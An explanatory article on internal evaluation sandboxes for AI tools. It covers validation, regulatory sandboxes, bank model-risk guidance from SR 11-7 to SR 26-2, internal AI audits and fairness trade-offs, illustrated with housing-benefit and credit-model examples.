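# Internal evaluation sandboxes for AI tools: testing, validating and correcting systems before and after release

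## What an internal evaluation sandbox is and how a tool passes through it

An internal evaluation sandbox is an isolated setting in which an organisation tests an AI tool without affecting real people, records or systems. The term also covers the procedure around that setting: who sets the standard the tool must meet, who runs the tests, who can demand changes and who decides on release. Banks, hospitals, public agencies, technology companies and AI laboratories all have some version of it. Some build the tools they test and others buy them. The organisation that builds a tool is its developer and the one that uses it is its deployer, though one organisation can be both. Testing starts before anyone depends on the tool and continues after release, because new versions, new users and new rules can invalidate earlier results.

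The word "sandbox" comes from computing. The glossary entry *Sandbox*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines it as a highly controlled environment in which an untrusted program runs with only the permissions it needs, usually without access to the file system or the network. An evaluation sandbox uses the same isolation to keep a bad tool from doing harm during the test, and adds people to find out whether the tool is bad and get it changed.

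### Testing, evaluation and validation

Testing means running the tool on chosen inputs, by a procedure others could repeat, and recording the outputs as evidence. Evaluation means judging that evidence against criteria. Validation is a narrower and harder task, which is to check, with evidence, that the tool does what its intended use requires in the setting where people will use it. For example, only validation would reveal that a speech-recognition tool is useless in a noisy ambulance, even though it might transcribe studio recordings almost perfectly and meet the accuracy requirement in its specification.

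NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025) arranges the terms in a hierarchy. Evaluation is the broadest and covers any documented judgement of how far something meets a set of criteria. Testing is one method of evaluation, and interviewing users is another. Verification and validation are evaluations with particular goals, and NIST takes both definitions from ISO 9000, the international vocabulary of quality management. Verification checks a product against its specification, while validation checks it against the needs of a particular use, which requires knowing the use, its context and the organisation's requirements.

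The terms testing, evaluation, verification and validation have no settled definitions. Microsoft's *AI Testing and Evaluation* acknowledges that the field has no single agreed way to categorise its tests. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems*, a draft four-stage method for building an assessment around an organisation's own objectives, came out in August 2026 with a request for comments on how to define all four terms. A document titled "validation report" may therefore contain only tests against the developer's specification, so a buyer has to check what the tests were meant to establish.

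### Regulatory sandboxes

Unlike an internal sandbox, a regulatory sandbox is run by a public authority, which lets selected companies try out a product under supervision for a limited time. Ciarravano and Seferi trace the name to the isolated environment programmers use for testing. Ahern (2025), in *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, attributes the idea to Sir Mark Walport, the UK government's chief scientific adviser, and says he modelled it on clinical trials of medicines. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority put the idea into practice for financial technology in 2016.

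Article 57 of the EU AI Act extends the idea to AI. Each member state must have at least one AI regulatory sandbox running, alone or jointly with others, by 2 August 2027. The Council of the EU approved a one-year delay to the original deadline in June 2026, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a notice from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS). A provider (roughly, the Act's word for a developer) agrees a plan with the authority, then develops, trains or tests its system under supervision, sometimes in real-world conditions, before putting it on the market. If a significant risk can't be effectively reduced, the authority can suspend the testing temporarily or permanently. At the end, the authority writes an exit report, which the provider can use as evidence of compliance. The provider remains liable for damage to third parties, but if it keeps to the plan and follows the authority's guidance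 in good faith, the authorities will not fine it for breaches of the Act.

An internal sandbox does not offer this protection. It also has no end date, because an organisation needs it for as long as it uses the tool, whereas an Article 57 regulatory sandbox serves systems on their way to market. Developers may also find a regulatory sandbox less attractive than it sounds because, as Ahern points out, the authority cannot relax legal rules for participants, and a system that completes the process gains no legal presumption that it complies with the Act.

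Regulatory sandboxes outside the AI Act can work differently. On 4 December 2026, EU member states agreed on principles for sandboxes in general, which allow temporary exemptions from specific legal requirements, according to The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (2026). Britain's medicines regulator, the MHRA, announced a sandbox for digital mental health technologies in *AI in Mental Health Airlock to support safe innovation* (2026). Datasphere Initiative's *Bridging governance and growth* counts 90 AI sandboxes in 39 countries, 46 of them regulatory, 15 operational and 13 a hybrid of the two. A buyer who hears that a tool "went through a sandbox" should therefore ask who ran it and what happened there.

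### Four settings for a test

Suppose a public agency that pays a housing benefit wants help choosing which applications a caseworker should check by hand before payment. A software company offers it a tool that scores each application and flags the doubtful ones. A flag doesn't reject an application, but it delays payment, so a wrong flag can leave an entitled person short of rent. If the tool misses an error, the agency may overpay someone and later reclaim money that person has already spent.

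The cheapest way to start testing is with recorded cases, which are old applications whose outcome the agency knows, or synthetic ones, which are made up to cover situations that are rare in the archive. Testers can rerun the same cases on every version and compare the results exactly, but they learn only how the tool handles past applications or ones they imagined themselves. The agency also knows the true answer only for old applications that a caseworker chose to check. Errors that nobody suspected are recorded as correct cases, so a tool that merely reproduces the caseworkers' old suspicions will look accurate. Caseworkers therefore have to check a random sample of old applications afresh.

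A simulated copy of the working system is more realistic. The tool runs inside a replica of the agency's case-management software, with dummy accounts and no connection to payments. This exposes faults in how the tool and the software work together, such as a date in the wrong format or a queue that jams at the end of the month. The replica cannot show how real applicants fill in forms, and its accuracy depends on how well it was built. If the tool is an agent, meaning an AI system that uses tools to take actions such as running code, the replica must also stop it from acting outside the test environment, which proved hard in 2026.

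In a silent trial, also called shadow mode and used in hospitals, the tool runs on live applications as they arrive, but the caseworkers deciding them do not see its output. This lets the agency check whether the tool's accuracy holds for current applicants. The agency still needs privacy safeguards because the data are real. It also cannot learn from the trial whether caseworkers would trust the tool's flags too readily or ignore them.

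In a limited pilot, a few caseworkers in one office see the tool's flags, and the agency can observe how the whole process works, including any delays. This is the only one of the four settings in which the tool's output can harm an applicant, and strictly speaking it lies outside the sandbox, so it comes last and the agency must be able to stop it quickly. One office may see very few unusual cases, and staff who know they are being watched may take more care than usual.

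A pilot evaluation called ARIA suggests that testing a tool in one setting, however thoroughly, may not show how risky it is in another. NIST (2025) tested chatbot applications with fixed prompts, red teaming (people deliberately trying to make the application break its rules) and field testing, in which people used the application much as they would in ordinary life. Risk scores ran up to 10, with higher scores meaning greater risk. A meal planner scored 6.30 on the fixed prompts but 2.80 in the field. An application for discussing television series without giving away the plot scored worse in the field, at 4.29, than on the fixed prompts, at 2.29.

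Part of the gap may come from how the scores were measured, because the field scores mix users' own ratings with those of expert annotators and the fixed-prompt scores do not. But the annotators' labels alone move in the same directions. The pilot used only eight fixed prompts for meals and three for television, so it is weak evidence of how large such gaps usually are. It does show that using a score from one kind of test to predict a score from another is unsafe.

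### From stated purpose to escalation

For the benefits tool, the head of the benefits programme, who will answer for the results, first writes a page describing what the tool is for. It picks out applications that probably contain an error, so that a caseworker checks them before payment. The programme head also states that the tool does not decide who is entitled and that nobody may use its scores to open a fraud investigation. The testers need this page because it defines the intended use they validate the tool against.

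The programme head then agrees criteria with the evaluation team, agency staff who did not choose the tool and are not responsible for the project's deadline. They decide how often a flag must be right, how many errors the tool may miss and how long a flagged applicant may wait. They also decide how far results may differ between subgroups, which are parts of the affected population, such as age groups, whose results the team measures separately. Caseworkers and a housing charity comment on the draft criteria because they know which delays harm applicants. All this happens before anyone sees a result, so that the people who want the tool cannot set the pass mark just below its score. The team chooses its tests according to what could go wrong, an approach also used in ISO's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 2* (2025), an international technical specification.

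In the evaluation team's tests, the tool does well on recorded cases, but in the replica of the case system it flags nearly every application that arrived on paper. The team finds that clerks who type up paper forms leave the box for a second income blank, and the tool treats a blank as missing evidence. Most people who apply on paper are older, so the formatting fault also causes a difference in results between age groups. The team writes this up as a finding, with the version it tested, the criterion the tool failed, the people affected and the seriousness of the effect.

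The programme head turns a finding into corrective action, a required change with an owner, a deadline and a retest. The software company owns the change to how the tool handles blanks, and the agency's IT manager owns the change to the clerks' form. The evaluation team, rather than either owner, decides whether the repair worked. It reruns the whole set of tests and adds paper applications that the company has never seen. If the team reran only the failed cases, it would miss any damage the repair did elsewhere, and it might pass a patch that works only on those cases.

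The new version passes, and a silent trial on live applications goes well enough. A senior official with authority over the service and no stake in the project then decides whether to release it. The official has the evaluation team's report and is free to refuse. The official approves a pilot in one office and, if that goes well, a staged release, in which a small share of caseworkers get the tool first and access widens only if results on preset measures stay acceptable. Before the pilot opens, the IT manager rehearses a rollback, which returns users to the previous version after a fault. If there is no previous version, caseworkers go back to choosing applications by hand.

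After release, the service manager monitors the same measures. Caseworkers keep checking a random sample of unflagged applications, because the agency would otherwise not learn what the tool misses. The tool returns to the sandbox after events such as a new version from the company, a change in the benefit rules or a redesigned form, even if the measures still look good. NIST also treats evaluation results as valid only for a limited time, because the conditions around an AI system change and some systems themselves change through continuous learning.

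Some months later, an adviser at the housing charity notices that clients who have just left temporary accommodation keep having to wait for their money. Their recent changes of address seem to trigger the flag. There are too few of these clients to affect the averages that the service manager watches. The adviser tells a caseworker, who passes the report to the service manager. The service manager can pause the flags the same day and must inform the senior official. Escalation means passing a finding of harm, as here, to someone with the authority to stop or change the tool. The evaluation team adds recent movers to its test cases and its list of subgroups, and starts finding, correcting and retesting again.

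### Who reviews, and why the deployer tests again

In first-party review, the developer checks its own tool. In second-party review, a customer, here the agency, checks a tool it is buying or using. In third-party review, a body independent of both checks the tool, such as an assessor who applies a published standard. These labels describe the reviewer's relation to the tool, not the quality of the review. A careful test team inside the software company is still a first-party reviewer, and so is the agency if it builds its own tool. A third party may be the most independent reviewer but know the least about how a housing office runs.

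The agency has reason to pay for further testing, even though the software company tested the tool before selling it, because each knows things the other doesn't. NIST observes that a model's developer understands the model in depth but is unlikely to know how resellers, service providers and end users will use it. The end user knows the requirements and the context but lacks the developer's technical insight. The company could verify its tool against a specification, but it couldn't validate the tool for an office where clerks leave a box blank, because it didn't know about this practice.

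A developer's claims can also be true but irrelevant. NTIA's *Purpose of Evaluation* (2024), from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, distinguishes checking whether a system performs as its developer claims from judging it against independent criteria. Checking claims is attractive because it tends to give a yes-or-no answer and because US consumer protection law often provides a remedy when a claim is false. But the company might truthfully report excellent accuracy on applications to an online-only benefit somewhere else, and only the agency's own criteria would expose the gap. In NTIA's view, every organisation in the chain should be accountable for its own part, much as businesses rely on audited reports from their payroll processors and supply audited reports in turn.

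A small agency can run a tool on its own cases even if it has no one who can examine the model or the company refuses to open it up, because the test requires only inputs and outputs. NTIA acknowledges that trade secrets can make an evaluation hard to replicate. To limit costs, the agency can ask for the company's test reports instead of repeating every test. Under NIST's outline, these reports should state what the testers could and could not measure, how uncertain the results are and how generally they apply. The agency can then focus its own testing on what differs from one site to the next, namely its applicants, forms, software and staff. How much testing it needs to do depends on the stakes. A silent trial is necessary for a tool that can delay someone's rent money, but probably not for one that sorts the office mail.

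## Internal reviewers at banks and technology companies, from 2011

US banks had to organise this kind of review early, because they already used statistical models to decide who could borrow and how much capital to hold against losses. In April 2011 two of their federal regulators, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), issued joint guidance on the risks of those models, which bankers call SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve's cover letter, *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), has a much longer attachment, the OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011). Earlier OCC guidance, from 2000, had concentrated on validation. The 2011 text also covers how banks build and use models and who oversees them.

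The regulators define a model as a quantitative method that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theory to turn input data into estimates. This includes both machine-learning credit scores and simple formulas. The regulators name two sources of risk, errors in the model and misuse of a sound model. Checking the mathematics alone is therefore not enough to determine whether a model is safe to use.

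### Effective challenge

The guiding principle of SR 11-7 is effective challenge, which the regulators define as critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limitations and get it changed. It depends on incentives, competence and influence. A reviewer whose bonus depends on the launch has little incentive to find fault, and one who knows statistics but has never seen how the bank lends may miss a serious fault. Even an honest expert needs influence, or the bank can ignore the findings. The regulators therefore ask banks to give validation staff explicit authority to challenge developers and to have them report to someone with enough standing to get problems fixed.

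People who use a model also challenge it, but the regulators warn banks not to rely on them. Users look mainly at what affects their own measured performance and seldom dispute an error in their favour. A loan department that earns more by lending more is unlikely to complain that a model approves too many applicants. Banks should generally assign validation to people who neither built nor use the model and have no stake in whether it passes. Developers may do some of the work if someone independent reviews it critically and adds tests.

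### Validating a credit model

Suppose a bank builds a model to estimate the chance that an applicant for a personal loan will default, or stop repaying, within two years. The developers used records of loans made in branches, but the bank now wants to use the model for online applications too.

Validators first assess the model's conceptual soundness, meaning the quality of its design and the evidence behind it. They read the documentation, question the choice of variables and compare the model with alternatives. They also check whether the data represent the people the bank will lend to, and here they find that the data include no online applicants. Then they run a sensitivity analysis, changing the inputs slightly to see how the output changes. If a 1% cut in an applicant's income moves the estimated chance of default from 3% to 9%, the model is unstable. Changing several inputs together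 can expose unexpected interactions, and testing extreme values shows where the model stops working.

Under SR 11-7, a bank that lacks the data to validate a new use must tell users and senior management, and add other controls. The bank in this example might set a low limit on online loans while it gathers evidence.

Outcomes analysis compares the model's estimates with what happened. Its best-known form is back-testing, in which the bank tests the model on a period not used to build it and waits for the full length of the forecast, here two years. If the model gave each of 2,000 online borrowers a 4% chance of default, the bank would expect 80 defaults. If borrowers defaulted independently, the count would fall between about 63 and 97 in 95% of such groups, so the bank would need to explain 140 defaults. But a recession hits many borrowers at once, which widens the plausible range. The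 validators have to work out whether the economy worsened or the model left something out.

A model can also rank borrowers correctly from safest to riskiest and still underestimate the risk of all of them, so the validators test the ranking and the level of predicted risk separately. Checking whether the errors fall more heavily on one subgroup requires separate measures of bias. Because two years is a long time to lend on a bad estimate, the regulators also want early-warning measures to supplement the full back-test, such as the share of borrowers who miss a payment in the first three months.

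Ongoing monitoring starts when the model goes into use. Staff check that the input data are still accurate and that only approved people can alter the code. They compare the model's estimates with a benchmark, such as scores from a credit bureau. Close agreement is evidence in the model's favour, but the regulators warn against relying on it too much. Staff also study overrides, when a loan officer goes against the model. If officers keep approving self-employed applicants whom the model rates as poor risks, and those borrowers repay, the model probably needs revision.

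A bank that buys its credit model has to do all this with less information. SR 11-7 applies the same principles to purchased models, and the regulators expect the vendor to supply test results and state where its product may not work well. If the vendor keeps its code secret, the bank can rely more on sensitivity analysis and benchmarking, but it still has to compare the model's estimates with the behaviour of its own borrowers. The regulators also want a contingency plan in case the vendor stops supporting the product.

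### The 2026 replacement

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced SR 11-7 with a shorter text, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), numbered SR 26-2. They kept all three parts of validation and effective challenge, which they now describe as the work of people with suitable expertise, sufficient independence and the standing to bring about change. But they cut much of the practical detail. According to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the two texts, the regulators dropped their detailed treatment of overrides, early-warning measures, benchmarking, and pay and separate reporting lines for validators.

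The new guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The earlier threshold was $1 billion, according to Orrick. The guidance may also be relevant to smaller banks that rely heavily on complex models. Banks of any size can vary their effort with a model's materiality, meaning how much business depends on it and how important its purpose is. For an immaterial model, it may be enough to keep it on a list and watch for changes that would make it material.

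SR 26-2 is also explicitly unenforceable, so supervisors will not criticize a bank merely for ignoring it. A footnote preserves their power to act against violations of law and against "unsafe or unsound practices" that result from poor management of model risk. An examiner presumably can't object to a missing back-test alone, but could object if an unchecked model were leading the bank to lend recklessly.

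The regulators now hold that the quality of validation depends on how rigorous and effective the review is, not on where validators sit in the organisation. In 2011 they had already written that independence was not an end in itself and that banks should judge it by actions and outcomes. Unlike the current text, the 2011 text also described arrangements that make independence more likely, and a validation team could cite them when it asked for more authority.

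The other large change is a footnote that excludes generative AI, which produces text or other content, and agentic AI, because both are "novel and rapidly evolving". The credit model in the example remains covered even if it uses machine learning, but a chatbot that explains loan terms to customers or an agent that moves money between accounts is not. Banks must choose controls for these excluded systems under their general risk management. In its own April release, the OCC announced that the three regulators would formally ask for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI.

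### Flexibility and its critics

The best argument for the change is that following SR 11-7 had become a rigid routine. Orrick reports that banks and the OCC thought people were applying it more rigidly than intended, especially at community banks. FindKnowDo's *OCC Updates Exam Policies to Reduce Burdens for Community Banks* describes an earlier bulletin in which the OCC confirmed that these banks do not have to validate their models every year. The 2011 text supports the OCC's position. It calls for a review of each model at least once a year, but that review could simply confirm that earlier validation was still good enough. A small bank that fully revalidated a stable model every year was spending money the regulators hadn't asked it to spend, perhaps leaving less for work on riskier models.

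The industry wanted support for adopting AI as well as less paperwork. The Consumer Bankers Association (2025), which lobbies for retail banks, had asked the government for an "innovation-centric" approach to model risk that would encourage adoption. Regulators now describe the continued use of models as essential to banks' competitiveness. Stanley (2026), in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, reports that regulators consider definitive guidance on generative AI impractical while the technology is changing so fast, but insists that banks still have to face the risks.

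Critics reply that the exclusion leaves banks without guidance on the tools they understand least. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion column in American Banker, makes this complaint about agents in particular. The complaint gained some support in November 2026, when the OCC (2026) published a framework to help its examiners assess AI, mainly generative and agentic AI, which it calls "Super Intelligence" after a recent executive order. Examiners may classify a system by the consequences of its failure rather than its technical sophistication. In the framework's example, a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps with internal drafts. SR 26-2 defines its scope largely by technique and covers neither system.

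The gap has therefore narrowed since April, but only through advice to examiners. The OCC framework creates no enforceable requirements for banks, according to *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster. State agencies, which supervise about 79% of US banks, have a comparable aid. Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026) reports that their umbrella group published questions, document lists and risk tiers in September. Federal scrutiny has also continued. The Daily Record (2026) reported in June that regulators were trying to assess how banks were coping with fast-evolving systems such as Anthropic's model Mythos.

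Enforcement is the more serious worry. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee has asked regulators to scrap separate policies that make it harder for examiners to issue and escalate criticism. The senator feared that these policies would hamper oversight of AI-related risks. Compliance Alliance's *OCC Acts to Improve Transparency and Consistency to Bank Enforcement and Supervisory Standards* explains that the OCC's revised enforcement policy still lets it act against a large or complex bank over practices that would not bring the same response at a community bank. But a validator inside that large or complex bank can no longer argue that an examiner will object if the department head refuses to fix the model.

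Flexibility makes sense for a small bank with a few simple models, but it is harder to justify for the banks SR 26-2 mainly targets, which can afford separate validation teams and have the most complicated models to check. These banks now also have to defend whatever approach they choose. ProSight's *How SR 26-2 Changes the Model Risk Playbook* identifies this burden as a consequence of greater freedom. Loan losses can't yet settle the dispute, because a two-year forecast made the day the new guidance appeared can't be fully back-tested until April 2028.

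### An internal audit for technology companies

Unlike banks, technology companies took up internal review as a way to apply the ethical principles for AI that many of them had published by 2020. They had no proven method for applying these principles to a product. Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020), most of whom worked at Google, proposed one in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*. They argued that outside auditors usually arrive after a product has affected people, and see only its outputs. Employees can examine the training data and unfinished versions, and can recommend abandoning a product before launch.

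Their audit has five stages, each of which leaves documents behind. ("Artifact" is the software industry's word for a document or other product of the work.)

| Stage | What the auditors do | Documents |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Clarify the system's purpose and look for likely harms | Statement of ethical principles and product requirements, both from the product team; ethical review of the intended use; social impact assessment |
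| Mapping | Find out who builds the system and how; begin the failure analysis | Stakeholder map and contact list; map of the development process; engineering overview; review of the design history; report or transcripts from interviews |
| Artifact collection | Gather existing records and pursue missing ones | Audit checklist; model cards; datasheets |
| Testing | Try to make the system fail | Results of adversarial tests; ethical risk chart |
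| Reflection | Compare the results with the principles and plan repairs | Final failure analysis; remediation and risk mitigation plan; algorithmic design history file; summary report |

Raji and colleagues illustrate the audit with an invented consultancy, Company X, and its two clients. One wants a photo booth that takes a picture when the customer smiles, and the other wants a tool that screens for child abuse. At the scoping stage, the photo booth looks harmless because the worst outcome is a dissatisfied or excluded customer. Errors by the screening tool could lead to a child's death or the separation of a family.

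During mapping, the auditors begin a failure modes and effects analysis, a method borrowed from aerospace and other safety engineering. They collect known problems from the research literature and from interviews with designers, engineers and managers. Then they list how the system could fail and how each failure would affect people. The smile detector may not work for autistic people, or for people from cultures where it isn't usual to smile in formal photographs. The screening tool may raise false alarms, which overwhelm staff and can break up families that might have recovered, or it may miss a child in danger. Raji and colleagues point out that choosing between fewer false alarms and fewer missed cases depends on values, so someone has to state those values openly.

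The auditors next collect the records. A datasheet describes where a dataset came from and what it contains, while a model card describes a model's intended uses and its performance for different groups. The smile detector's datasheet shows that nearly 78% of the faces in its training data belong to people aged 45 or under. Its model card includes a warning that someone might mistake a smile for a sign of happiness. If these documents are missing, the auditors may write them or require the product team to do so.

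The auditors then use the failure analysis to decide what to test first. For the photo booth, they use images chosen to confuse the detector and find that it does worse for some underrepresented groups. For the screening tool, they would run made-up profiles and vary details that correlate with race or poverty, to see whether the model treats these details as signs of abuse. They rate each failure's risk as high, middle or low based on its likelihood and severity, and add their findings to the failure analysis.

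At the reflection stage, Company X could approve the photo booth on the condition that it retrains the detector on more varied faces, leaves the automatic trigger off by default, asks customers to opt in on the screen and tells them how it handles their images. Work on the screening tool might stall or end there, pending further inquiry into whether its use is ethical and whether the team can make the repairs.

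Because Company X is fictional, the example illustrates the method but does not show that real auditors, working to a launch date, would find the same faults. Raji and colleagues call the process "boring, slow, meticulous and methodical" and accept that it clashes with the usual pace of AI development. They leave open which products deserve a full audit and how close a system's performance must be across groups. Without a number for the second, an engineering team can't know when it has finished.

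### From a finding to a corrective action

In the credit example, the model predicted that 4% of online borrowers would default, but 140 of 2,000 did, or 7%. If the validators have ruled out a recession as the cause, SR 11-7 gives the bank several ways to respond, depending on how serious the fault is.

| Action | When it fits | In the credit model |
|---|---|---|
| Limit the use | The fault affects some cases, or the bank needs time for a repair | Use the model only in branches; staff assess online applications by hand |
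| Adjust the output | The error is steady and the bank knows its size | Add three percentage points to every online estimate |
| Recalibrate | The model ranks borrowers correctly but gets the level of risk wrong | Keep the variables and refit the estimates to recent online loans |
| Rebuild | The ranking is wrong too, or an important variable is missing | Develop a new model with data on online applicants |
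| Withdraw | No repair within the model's design would be enough | Stop using it and return to manual decisions or another model |

A bank can combine these measures. When validators find a significant deficiency, the regulators want the bank to stop using the model, or to limit its use very tightly, until the problem is resolved. Limiting use is often the first step, whatever the repair. The regulators are wary of adjustments that stay in place for years. A cautious adjustment can become an excuse for not improving the model, and if it grows too large, loan officers may start to ignore the estimates.

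A corrected model also needs a retest. SR 11-7 recommends running the old and new versions in parallel and comparing both with what borrowers went on to do. The bank should use later loans for this, because a model refitted to the 2,000 original loans will do well on them. If the new version does not beat the old one, it probably needs more work before the bank adopts it. Adjustments and recalibrations require independent review, and a rebuilt model must be validated again.

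The fix may also be a change outside the model. The photo booth's opt-in screen and default setting would protect customers even if the detector stayed the same. A reviewer who can recommend only changes to the model would miss such fixes, which are sometimes the quickest.

Neither SR 11-7 nor the framework from Raji and colleagues includes a standard form for recording this, but together they indicate what a remediation record must hold. The record starts with the finding, including the version tested, the evidence, the threshold the model missed and the people affected. It then lists the chosen action and the reason for it, the owner, the deadline and any interim limit on use. After the retest, the validators add the results and either close the finding or send it back. If management decides to leave part of the problem unfixed, the record should show who accepted it and when that exception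 expires.

In a bank, this record belongs alongside the model inventory, which lists all the bank's models with their purposes, restrictions, responsible staff and validation dates. Raji and colleagues would put it in the algorithmic design history file, an idea borrowed from medical device makers. The file should let someone reconstruct the main decisions long afterwards. A new validator of the credit model, for example, might wonder why every online estimate carries an extra three points.

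### Reviewers on the company payroll

All these reviewers are paid by the organisation whose tool they review. Raji and colleagues concede that internal auditors share an interest with the people they audit, and that an audit can become a way to protect the company's reputation.

SR 11-7 first addresses the problem through reviewers' personal incentives. A bank can have validators and developers report to different managers, and tie validators' pay to the quality of their reviews. Internal auditors check whether validators have the right incentives to find and report faults, and an auditor who helped with validation may not assess the overall system. Control staff can restrict a model's use. These measures deal well with a conflict between a validator and a loan department that wants its model approved, because they give the validator support from elsewhere in the bank.

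Internal reviewers are less help when a fault benefits the whole company, or at least does it no harm. A bank that underestimates defaults will eventually lose money, so it has a reason to find that error. If its model wrongly rejects reliable borrowers from a small subgroup, those borrowers bear most of the harm. SR 26-2 makes this problem worse by defining model risk as the potential for adverse *financial* consequences, where the 2011 definition covered adverse consequences in general. Fair-lending law still applies, but a validator who kept strictly to the new definition might not look for the problem. The 2026 text also gives "an urgent business need" as a possible reason to use a model before validation is complete, if the bank adds suitable controls, and a loan department is likely to claim such a need.

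Raji and colleagues pay more attention to harm outside the company. Their ethical review includes independent experts and members of marginalised groups, who may notice assumptions that employees share. They also want auditors to follow a fixed procedure, citing surveys in which companies were more willing to respect the results of tax audits that used an established method. The comparison is imperfect, since a tax authority can penalise a company that ignores it. In their framework, auditors present findings to the company's leaders and help plan repairs, but have no stated power to hold back a release. A technology company that adopts the framework would do well to give its auditors that power, as banks do.

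SR 11-7 also suggests testing whether reviewers have any influence by looking for cases in which validation led the bank to change a model or its use. If there are none after several years and dozens of models, the reviewers were probably ignored, though it is possible that the models were excellent. Raji and colleagues add that internal audits have helped to control risk in finance, aviation and medicine, where they are one part of a wider system of checks. Outside assessors can also use internal audit files to check what a company's reviewers found and how the company responded.

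## Measuring accuracy, bias and risk, from 2016

Raji and colleagues did not say how similar a system's performance must be across groups. No single number can settle this, because there are several reasonable measures of equal treatment. Two 2016 papers showed that an imperfect tool usually can't treat groups equally on all of them. An organisation has to choose which measures to use, and should do so before it sees any results.

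### Accuracy and error rates in the benefits example

Suppose the evaluation team runs the housing-benefit tool on 4,000 old applications that caseworkers have rechecked. The team therefore knows which applications are faulty (contain an error) and which are sound. The applicants belong to two groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Faulty applications | 300 | 300 |
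| Flagged and faulty | 210 | 210 |
| Flagged but sound | 140 | 140 |
| Sensitivity | 210 of 300, or 70% | 210 of 300, or 70% |
| Positive predictive value | 210 of 350, or 60% | 210 of 350, or 60% |
| False positive rate | 140 of 700, or 20% | 140 of 2,700, or 5.2% |

Sensitivity is the share of faulty applications that the tool flags, and positive predictive value is the share of flagged applications that are faulty. The tool does equally well for both groups on these two measures. However, its false positive rate, the share of sound applications that it flags, is nearly four times as high for group A as for group B. Applicants in group A who have made no mistake are therefore that much more likely to wait for the rent money. The cause is a difference in base rates, the share of applications that are faulty, which is 30% in group A and 10% in group B.

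Overall accuracy does not show any of this. The tool classifies 88.5% of the applications correctly, but a tool that never flagged anything would classify 85% correctly.

If the tool gives a score instead of a flag, the team can also check its calibration. Scores are calibrated if they match how often errors occur in each group, so about 30% of each group's applications with a score of 0.3 should be faulty. Calibration alone doesn't make a tool useful. If 30% of applications in group A and 10% in group B are faulty, a tool that scores everyone in group A 0.3 and everyone in group B 0.1 is calibrated, but it doesn't help a caseworker choose between two applicants in the same group.

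### Why no tool can equalise everything

The conflict between these measures became famous through COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica reported that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to be rated high-risk. Defenders of COMPAS replied that defendants with the same score reoffended at about the same rate, whatever their race.

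*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2016) showed that the two findings are compatible. In ProPublica's data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. COMPAS had a false positive rate of 45% for Black defendants and 23% for white defendants. It missed 28% of the Black defendants who reoffended and 48% of the white ones.

The proof needs only counting. Suppose a group has N applications and a base rate p, so pN applications are faulty. With sensitivity s, the tool correctly flags spN of them. If its predictive value is v, the correct flags are a fraction v of all flags, so there must be spN(1 − v)/v wrong ones. Dividing by the (1 − p)N sound applications gives

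false positive rate = s × (1 − v)/v × p/(1 − p)

The false positive rate is 0.7 × 0.4/0.6 × 0.3/0.7, or 20%, for group A and 0.7 × 0.4/0.6 × 0.1/0.9, or 5.2%, for group B. If two groups have the same s and v but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ unless the tool never flags a sound application or never catches a faulty one.

The agency could still require equal false positive rates. It could flag more applications in group B until 20% of the sound ones, or 540, were wrongly flagged. Even if the extra flags caught all 300 faulty applications in group B, only 300 of the 840 flags (36%) would be correct, compared with 60% in group A. The agency could instead flag fewer applications in group A, but it would then miss more of that group's faulty applications.

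In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a similar result for scores. For the benefits tool, their three conditions would be that scores are calibrated within each group, that faulty applications have the same average score in both groups, and that sound applications do too.

In both groups, x is the average score for faulty applications and y the average for sound ones. Calibrated scores in each group must add up to its number of faulty applications, which is 300 in both. So 300x + 700y = 300 in group A, and 300x + 2,700y = 300 in group B. Subtracting the first equation from the second leaves 2,000y = 0, so y is 0 and x is 1. Every sound application must therefore score 0 and every faulty one 1, which means the tool never makes a mistake.

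If the base rates are equal, an imperfect tool can meet all three conditions, though the simplest way is to give everyone the same score. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that a tool can meet all three even approximately only if its predictions are close to perfect or the base rates are close to equal. Their theorem also covers human judgement, so the agency can't avoid the problem by going back to caseworkers.

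### Choosing a measure before the test

The agency therefore has to choose, as Amsterdam did for its welfare model. The argument for calibration and equal predictive value is that a flag should mean the same thing whoever the applicant is. If flags were right 60% of the time in group A and 36% in group B, a caseworker would have good reason to take flags in group A more seriously, and would end up treating people differently because of their group.

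The philosopher Brian Hedden goes further in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, arguing that of eleven proposed criteria, none except perhaps calibration is necessary for fairness. In a simplified version of his counterexample, one room holds ten people whose coins land heads 90% of the time and ten whose coins land heads 10% of the time. In a second room the figures are 60% and 40%. On average, half the flips in each room land heads, and the best prediction for each coin is its likelier side. But this wrongly predicts heads for 10% of the tails in the first room and 40% of those in the second. It seems odd to call that unfair to the people in the second room, since their coins are just harder to predict.

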